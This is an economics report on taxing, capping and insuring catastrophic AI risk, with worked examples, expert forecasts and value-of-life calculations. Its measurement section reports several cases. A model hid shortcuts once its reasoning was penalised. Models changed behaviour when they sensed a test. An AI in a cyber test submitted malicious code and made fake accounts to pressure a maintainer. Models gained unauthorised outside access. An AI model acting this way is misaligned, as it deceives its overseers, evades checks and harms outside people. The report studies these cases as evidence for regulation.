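# Taxes, tradable permits and mandatory insurance as ways to price catastrophic AI risk

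## Why developers do not pay for the risk they impose, and three ways to charge them

Pricing catastrophic AI risk means making frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, pay in proportion to the chance of disaster they create for others. A disaster here is an event that causes mass deaths or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or an AI system escaping human control. Human extinction is the extreme case. American state laws set lower thresholds. New York's law, in the text published by the State Senate, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

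Economists have three main tools for making developers pay for the risk they impose. A government can tax the risk. It can cap the risk and let companies trade rights under the cap. Or it can make companies liable for the harm they do and require them to insure against that liability.

### A cost that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in prices. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) classify the catastrophic risk of frontier AI as a harmful externality, because the developer collects the gains from a more powerful model while all of society, including future generations, bears the risk. They add that the risk does harm even if the catastrophe never happens, because people fear it and respond to that fear.

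The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguished an investment's return to the investor from its return to society. The two differ when one person, while providing a paid service to another, harms people who cannot make anyone compensate them. His best-known example is factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables, dirtied the washing and made townspeople pay for extra lighting. A less familiar example is closer to AI. When a foreign investment leads to war, or to preparations against war, Pigou wanted the cost of these subtracted from the investor's interest to find the nation's gain. He thought the result could easily be negative even when the investor earned a very high return.

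Some numbers make the gap visible. Take as the unit of risk a one-in-a-million chance per year of a defined catastrophe, and suppose that the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm to outsiders (a round figure, for illustration only). One risk unit then carries an expected harm to others of

$20 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $20 million a year.

Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe. Its own expected loss from the same unit of risk is $0.5 million. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend at most $0.5 million to remove the unit. If removal costs $10 million, the developer will leave the risk in place, even though removing it would be worth $20 million to other people.

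Let *p* be the added probability of catastrophe, *L* the developer's own loss and *H* the harm to everyone else. The developer gains from taking the risk whenever the profit exceeds *pL*, but society as a whole gains only if the profit exceeds *p*(*L* + *H*). Any project with a profit between these two amounts, here $0.5 million and $20.5 million per risk unit, goes ahead and does more harm than good.

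This gap can arise even when the developer is not reckless, and financial prudence does not close it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines an AI project's value to an investor as its expected return minus a penalty for how much that return might vary. Neither term includes harm to outsiders unless somebody deliberately adds it. Contracts can make *L* smaller still. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, states in a model bill that frontier developers routinely pass liability to business customers who have little ability to test the models.

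An AI developer cannot bargain with everyone it puts at risk, because a catastrophe could hurt billions of people, many of them not yet born. Ronald Coase, who criticised the Pigouvian tradition in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that a factory and its neighbours can settle such matters between themselves when bargaining costs little, which is plausible when few people are involved. Pigou thought that private contracts cannot repair a harm to people outside the contract, but that the state can, most obviously with "bounties and taxes". His examples were the special taxes on alcohol, and Britain's petrol duty and car licence, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

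Bounties are for the opposite case, where society gains more than the investor does. Pigou thought scientific research the most important example, and AI developers produce benefits of that sort too. They may deserve a subsidy for those benefits, which is a reason to tax the risk rather than AI in general. A tax on revenue or computing power falls on a careful developer as heavily as on a careless one. Most of the taxes now under discussion are of this broad type or have other purposes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data-centre electricity, chips, tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), layoffs and other things, but none of the 34 is based on the probability of a catastrophe.

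### Why an equal limit for everyone wastes money

Pigou also allowed for direct control. Where many private interests interact in complicated ways, as in town planning, he thought an authority might have to set limits itself. For catastrophic risk, the natural limit is a risk budget, a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe that all developers together may impose in a period. Probabilities this small can be added with almost no error. If two developers each impose ten risk units, and their risks are independent, the combined probability is only one in ten billion less than twenty units.

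The simplest way to divide a risk budget is to give each company the same quota. Suppose developers A and B each impose ten units of risk, and the regulator sets a total budget of ten. Removing a unit costs A $10 million and B $40 million, perhaps because the same safeguards would make B's product worse for its paying customers. Under equal quotas, each developer must remove five units, which costs A $50 million and B $200 million, for a total of $250 million. If A removed all ten units instead, the public would be just as safe and the total cost would be $100 million.

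The regulator does not know what safeguards cost each company, so it cannot tell that it should order A to do the work. A company that expects such an order also has reason to exaggerate its costs. A price avoids this problem. If the regulator charges $20 million for each risk unit, which is the expected harm to others, A will remove all ten of its units because removing each one costs only $10 million. B will pay the charge because removing a unit would cost it $40 million. Ten units are removed at a cost of $100 million, and the regulator has to estimate the harm but does not need to ask either company what its safeguards cost.

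Trading permits produces the same result. The regulator gives each developer five permits, each covering one unit of risk. B has ten units, and removing one would cost it $40 million, so it will pay up to that much for another permit. Removing a unit costs A $10 million, so A will sell a permit for anything above that. If they agree on $20 million per permit, A sells all five of its permits to B and removes ten units, while B removes none.

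| | Units A removes | Units B removes | Spent on safeguards | A's net bill | B's net bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quota | 5 | 5 | $250m | $50m | $200m |
| Charge of $20m per unit | 10 | 0 | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| Five free permits each, traded at $20m | 10 | 0 | $100m | $0 | $100m |

The last two columns explain much of the politics. The $200 million B pays under the charge isn't lost to society, because the government can spend it on something else, but the companies still have to find the money. A does worse under the charge than under the wasteful quota. Both companies do best with free permits, so they have good reason to lobby for them. If the regulator auctioned the permits at $20 million instead of giving them away, the companies' bills would be the same as under the charge.

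In practice, the first safeguards are usually cheap and the last ones expensive, but the same reasoning applies. Each developer keeps removing risk until the next unit would cost more to remove than the charge or a permit. Because all developers face the same price, shifting the work between companies could not lower the total cost.

Many people are bothered that B goes on imposing all ten of its units. Faivre and Cen list this among the standard objections to corrective taxes, that companies may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as long as that is profitable. In the example, B's choice is right, because removing its units would cost twice the harm they threaten. But the example rests on two demanding assumptions, that $20 million is the right figure and that a unit of risk from B is as bad as a unit from A.

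### Paying before the harm and paying after it

The charge in the example is a Pigouvian tax, here called a risk charge. Developers pay it on each unit of risk they impose, at a rate equal to the expected harm to others. The regulator sets the price, and developers decide how much risk remains. With tradable permits, the regulator instead sets the total amount of risk, and trading determines the price.

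The charge and the permit scheme give different results when costs change. Suppose a technical advance cuts B's cost of removing a unit from $40 million to $15 million. Under a $20 million charge, B now removes its ten units as well, and the total falls to zero. Under the permit scheme, the total stays at ten units and the permits get cheaper. Permits for catastrophic risk have so far mostly been proposed rather than used. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a permit market for AI, but it focuses on the efficient use of computing power.

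Both instruments apply before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, applies afterwards. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless. If it were certain to pay in full, a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 trillion bill would affect its decisions as much as a $20 million charge, and A and B would make the same choices as before. Liability is attractive because no official would have to estimate the probability. The developer would do that itself, and a court would assess the losses later. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

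Insurance turns that later bill into a price the developer pays in advance. The insurer estimates the chance of a claim and sets a premium to cover the expected payout, its own costs and a profit. A client that becomes safer can then ask for a lower premium. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial building owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements to negotiate better rates. Where insurance is compulsory, a firm that cannot get it cannot operate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability cover, so when ships carrying Iranian oil could not get it, they could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

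*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that prevention is worth more when harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule based on a poor prediction can restrict far too much. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what happens, but victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation through slow and expensive courts. Liability does some of both, because payment comes after the harm but the threat of it encourages care beforehand.

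For catastrophes, most of these considerations favour payment in advance. A court award after a pandemic cannot revive the dead, so nearly all of the benefit of liability has to come from deterrence. Liability can also be combined with the other instruments. A developer can pay a charge this year and still owe damages if a catastrophe happens, though a government that used both at full strength would be charging the developer twice for the same harm.

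A fine for breaking a rule differs from a charge on risk, because a developer that follows the rule pays nothing for whatever risk it still imposes. New York's act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for violations such as failing to publish a required document or report an incident. California's law caps penalties at $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

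CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describe frontier-AI rules that American states and the European Union had enacted by the end of 2026. These rules centre on safety frameworks, risk assessment and disclosure, and none of them charges a developer according to the chance of catastrophe it creates. The closest is a levy in New York, which will charge large developers a share of the state's costs of running its law, rather than an amount based on the risk they create. The amendments containing the levy take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

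### Four questions for any price

Whether a tax, permit scheme or insurance mandate works depends on whether anyone can measure the risk, what the risk is worth in money, who can pay, and what happens if the price is wrong.

The example assumed that everyone could see that A and B imposed ten units each. If A can persuade the regulator that it imposes only five, it halves its charge without making anyone safer. An insurer needs the same estimate to set a premium. Liability delays the official assessment until after the event, but the threat of a lawsuit can change what a developer does only if the developer judges its own risk beforehand.

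The value of $20 million a unit came from an assumed loss of $20 trillion. If the loss were $5 trillion and the companies' costs stayed the same, the right charge would be $5 million a unit, and neither company should remove anything. If the loss were $50 trillion, both should remove everything.

A developer's ability to pay matters most for liability. A developer worth $500 billion cannot pay $20 trillion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it only as much as a charge of $0.5 million per unit of risk would, which is one fortieth of the proper charge. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

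Suppose the regulator mistakenly sets the charge at $9 million instead of $11 million. Even A now prefers to pay the charge, and twenty units of risk remain instead of ten. A cap would have held the total at ten, but it would also have forced companies to buy safeguards even if they turned out to cost ten times as much as anyone expected. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm and the costs rise, a comparison the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in the 1970s.

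## Measuring the risk: what a charge or permit would be based on

A price of $20 million per risk unit can't be applied until someone counts the units. Carbon is easy to tax because burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so a government can tax the petrol without measuring the exhaust. Nobody has yet found anything that tracks the probability of an AI catastrophe as closely as petrol use tracks emissions.

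A charge or permit must be based on something that can be measured as a quantity, attributed to a particular company, and checked by an outsider without taking the company's word. It must also be expensive enough to fake that the cheapest way for a company to lower its figure is to lower its risk. The candidates are direct estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, proxies such as computing power or tested safeguards, and records of incidents.

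### Asking for the probability itself

The obvious way to estimate the risk is to ask experts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-run questions, estimated the probability of disasters before 2100. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold gap that hardly narrowed after the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the two estimates of mass death come to roughly 1,600 and 280 risk units a year for the whole industry.

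Narrower questions give more usable answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. In risk units, the new capability adds 12,000 a year and the precautions remove 11,000 of them. Most of the experts expected no model to reach that level before 2030, but later testing found that one already had.

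Even if everyone accepted the figure of 12,000 units, it would be hard to attribute them to particular companies. Suppose three developers offer models that are equally helpful to an attacker. Withdrawing one may barely reduce the danger, because the attacker can switch to another. Measured this way, each company adds almost nothing, although the three together add 12,000 units. A regulator could split the total by market share or some other rule, but each company's bill would then depend partly on the rule chosen.

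A scenario model is meant to make such estimates less of a guess by breaking the path to disaster into steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get useful help from an AI model, and how many of those would succeed. Each step is easier to argue about than the whole, but errors in the steps multiply. If four steps are each set 80% too high, the final estimate is more than ten times too high.

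Developers themselves mostly avoid putting numbers on the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after a series of incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for two of its models. The case for that rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These may be fair summaries of what the company knows, but a tax office would need a number to calculate a charge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

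The spread matters because an error in the probability directly causes an error in the bill. Developers A and B from the earlier example each have ten units of risk. Removing a unit costs A $10 million and B $40 million, and the charge is $20 million a unit. This time, we assume the regulator's estimates are wrong by the same factor for both.

| Regulator's estimate | First bill for each company | Charge per true unit | A removes | B removes | True units left |
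|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the truth | $20m | $2m | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct | $200m | $20m | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten times the truth | $2bn | $200m | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the low estimate, A saves only $2 million in charges for each unit it removes, so it removes none, though each removal would spare other people $20 million of expected harm. With the high estimate, B spends $400 million to prevent $200 million of expected harm. A cap doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because if the regulator counts only one unit for every ten that exist, a cap of ten units allows a hundred.

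Uneven errors are worse for a permit market. Suppose the regulator measures firm A's risk correctly but detects only a tenth of firm B's. When A sells B a permit, A removes one unit of actual risk and B can add ten. Total recorded risk stays the same, but total actual risk can rise by nine units.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A developer probably knows more about its own models than any panel does, so a regulator might want to ask it directly and reward a truthful answer. Scoring rules exist for this purpose. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a probability *q* pays a penalty proportional to (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes that the true probability is *p* expects to pay

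*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, that is, when the report is honest.

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to collect the part of the penalty that applies if it happens. Only (1 − *p*)*q*² remains, and that is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Other scoring rules also fail, because people can score the forecast only if extinction has not happened, and a forecast of zero then scores best.

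Survivors of a lesser catastrophe could still settle the penalty, but the probabilities are so small that a scoring rule would barely deter lying. Suppose a developer imposes ten risk units but reports only one, under a quadratic rule with $1 billion at stake. The lie raises its expected penalty by $1 billion × (0.000009)², or about eight cents, and saves it $180 million on the charge. With the same stake, a logarithmic rule, which punishes confident wrong forecasts much more heavily, would raise the expected cost of the lie to about $14,000.

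A regulator could instead score developers on their forecasts for questions that will be answered soon, such as how long outsiders will need to break a new safeguard. This would show which companies forecast well. No one knows whether skill at predicting next month's test results carries over to predicting events that may happen once in ten thousand years.

### Computing power, autonomy and reach

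A proxy replaces the probability with something easier to measure that ought to rise and fall with it. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, does well on three of the four conditions. It is a number, it can be attributed to one company, and an auditor can check it against records of chips and electricity. It does poorly on the fourth, because a company can make a model much safer without using less compute and would get no credit for doing so.

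Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more refined proxy called Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, for models that developers use inside their own companies. Its aim is to capture how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the industry's most widely deployed model.

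Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations of training compute. The agent has broad access to tools and a lasting memory but no right to release code by itself, so it gets an autonomy score of 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other products, which gives it a reach of 0.15. The result is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted calculations.

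The company in the example has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the scores are uncertain. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the example begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it only because the disclosure is incomplete. A charge proportional to the score would double for the same reason. This is the scheme's most attractive feature, since a company that wants a lower figure has to disclose more about what its agent can access.

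ECAR doesn't cover safeguards, so Mehta adds two measures that do. The first counts the hours experts spend attacking the model, with less weight for testers who depend on the company or have little access. The agent's 1,680 hours count as only 588, below the minimum of 1,000, mostly because the company's own staff did 1,200 of them and each staff hour counts as 0.3. The second measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must then isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

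Mehta's scheme imposes controls but no charges. Turning ECAR into a charge, or into permits for a set number of weighted calculations, would require a conversion rate between calculations and risk units, which is the probability estimate that the proxy was meant to avoid. The formula also doubles a model's score when its compute doubles, but no evidence shows that the chance of catastrophe doubles too.

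The relative scales cause a subtler problem. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it. That agent now defines the top of the scale, so the research agent's autonomy score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR halves, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which makes some sense for a supervisor who compares companies. But if a charge were based on this scale, everyone else's bill would fall whenever one developer built something more dangerous.

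### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Mehta models ECAR on the risk-weighted assets of banks. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more of this money. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50, so if the requirement is 8%, the bank needs $4 of its owners' money. If the bank uses its own model to calculate a weight of 20%, it needs only $1.60 and can lend out the other $2.40.

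Large banks may use their own models to assess credit risk, and these models give different results. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical borrowers. Differences between the models could move a bank's reported capital ratio as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were within one point.

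Some of that variation was honest disagreement, but Mehta also describes banks choosing favourable assumptions. In response, the Basel Committee set a floor on a bank's own figure for its total risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests the same for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and penalties for misreporting.

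A floor limits how much a company can gain by underestimating its own risk, but it doesn't make the standard formula accurate. That problem is much worse for AI than for banking. Banks can compare their models with many years of defaults, and the outliers in the 2013 exercise were still about 20% from the benchmark. The AI forecasters' medians differed by a factor of six or eight. Mehta acknowledges that capability has no balance sheet to audit, that no market continually reprices a lab's risk, and that a reviewer might object that the ratios and tiers give false assurance. Mehta replies that a pilot should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable for a trial of controls, but large charges based on the same evidence would be harder to defend.

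### What payment does to a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. A company that pays according to its score on dangerous-capability tests has an incentive to score low. It can do this without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer tools or less time, or by not trying very hard to find out what the model can do.

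Google found a similar effect during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not lead to a product. According to the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), cheating-related vocabulary in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. If a company had paid a fee for each mention, its total charge would have fallen by more than half while cheating became more common.

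Tests can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat the regulator, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among several changes that make it harder for monitors to catch misbehaving systems. Some of these changes are happening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

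*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does, which is more telling than how often it notices a test. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. A charge would need that estimate, because if a model does harm twice as often when it thinks nobody is testing it, a bill based on tests is half what it should be.

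Measures that outsiders produce by attacking a system are harder for its developer to manipulate. In 2025 the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how long the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold improvement, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. It would still be wrong to cut the developer's charge to a fortieth, because several hours of extra work would not deter someone planning a pandemic.

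### Counting incidents and near misses

An advantage of basing a charge or permit on incidents is that some have already happened. Catastrophes can't serve as a base because there have been none, and even a long period without one proves little about risks this small. If the annual risk were constant, it would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show, from that evidence alone, with 95% confidence that the risk was below ten units.

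Near misses are more common. In July 2026 AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did so in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Nine in 43 is an alarming rate, but it is not the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

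A regulator can turn near misses into a probability of disaster only if it knows how often such events lead to disaster. For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each mishap was to end in core damage, and treats those above one in a million as accident precursors. It can do this because engineers know which other pumps, valves and backup systems would have had to fail before the core was damaged. There is no comparable account of the steps between an AI model writing malicious code and a catastrophe.

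The count also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company charged for each incident would have had good reason to stop after the first search. All four cases occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, where a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. A regulator would therefore also have to divide the charge between the developer and the partner.

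Charging companies for each incident they report gives them a reason to hide incidents, which makes reported incidents a worse measure of risk. Penalizing companies more for concealing an incident than for having one would help, but only if someone outside the company could find the concealed incidents.

### What auditors can check today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level,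 and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A risk charge would need fourth-level audits because it gives companies a financial motive to deceive.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked solely from the company's own report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning but cannot discover facts the company left out, and a tax inspector would need more access and independence.

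Government testers are more independent but have limited capacity. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A charge that depended on those tests would have needed another basis in the meantime.

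Auditors with access to a company's records could probably verify how much compute it used, which systems a model can reach, whether a safeguard is running, and who tested the safeguard and with what access. These facts don't establish the probability of a catastrophe, but a regulator could base a charge on them by setting a high standard rate and lowering it for each precaution that an auditor confirms. The discounts would still be rough judgments about risk.

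The discounts would also have to expire. An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, and Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under a charge, the company would then pay the standard rate until an auditor reviewed it again.

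## How large a charge on extinction risk would be

Once a regulator has even a rough count of risk units, it needs a price for each one. In the earlier example that price was $20 million, because the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm to others. Extinction would do far more harm, and its price per unit depends mostly on what a life is worth in money and on whose lives count.

### The value of a statistical life

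Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people would pay for small cuts in risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much more they pay for safer products. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The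 uncertainty is large. When the department's main figure was $11.8 million, its range was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At a round $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans costs

340 million × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $3.4 billion.

That is 340 expected deaths, or $10 for each American. The department's current figure would raise it to $4.8 billion.

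American agencies usually count only American lives. But extinction would kill everyone, and the Biden administration did count harm to foreigners in its price for carbon. If each of the world's 8.3 billion people also counts for $10 million, the charge is $83 billion a unit. If the value of a life instead rises in proportion to income, the charge is about $14 billion, four times the American figure, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Scaling by income follows from the method, since poorer people can pay less for safety, but it values a life in a country with a thirtieth of American income at about $330,000. That is hard to defend when a company is imposing the danger on people who never agreed to it.

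A developer with $50 billion a year in revenue (another round figure) that imposes ten units of extinction risk would owe $34 billion if only American lives count, $140 billion if lives worldwide are valued by income, and $830 billion if all lives are valued equally. At any of these prices, Developers A and B would remove all their units, which would cost A $10 million per unit and B $40 million.

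The forecasters' median estimates of extinction risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, come to about 50 units a year for the superforecasters and 400 for the AI specialists. At $3.4 billion a unit, the industry would owe between $170 billion and $1.4 trillion a year. If all lives are valued equally, the higher estimate gives $33 trillion a year, which is more than the output of the United States.

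### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks the related question of how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

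A firmer argument uses the value of a life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk.

Jones's model allows for money that removes only part of it. People divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years, and at the end they face a single chance of extinction. If they spend *x*, that chance is

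δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, *T* is ten years, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

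At the best level of spending, *s*, as a share of income,

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. With deliberately low values, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. A rough solution with the baseline values gives 40% of GDP, but its approximations don't hold for a share that large. Solving the model exactly gives 15.8%.

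| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

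Optimal spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective, because very effective work needs less money and ineffective work is not worth funding. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, optimal spending is zero at a ten-year risk of 0.1%, and the superforecasters' estimate works out at a ten-year risk of 0.05%.

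In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones repeated the 8% figure and put the minimum at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These percentages are too high for the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $49 trillion and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, or by about 3,300 risk units. That reduction is worth $11 trillion at $3.4 billion per unit. The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 draft, which measures spending against a decade's output but the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the low estimate becomes 1.8% of one year's GDP spread over ten years, or about $56 billion a year. The baseline estimate falls to zero, because even the first and most productive spending would cost about $9 billion per unit removed.

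The argument from the value of life still holds after this correction, but it justifies spending hundreds of billions a year only if safety work is much cheaper than Jones assumes. It may well be, at least at first, because nobody has tried spending on the scale the baseline describes. A regulator could set a charge of $3.4 billion without knowing what safety work costs.

### A case that leaves out future generations

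Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's standard cost-benefit method to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over a decade, which gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in one.

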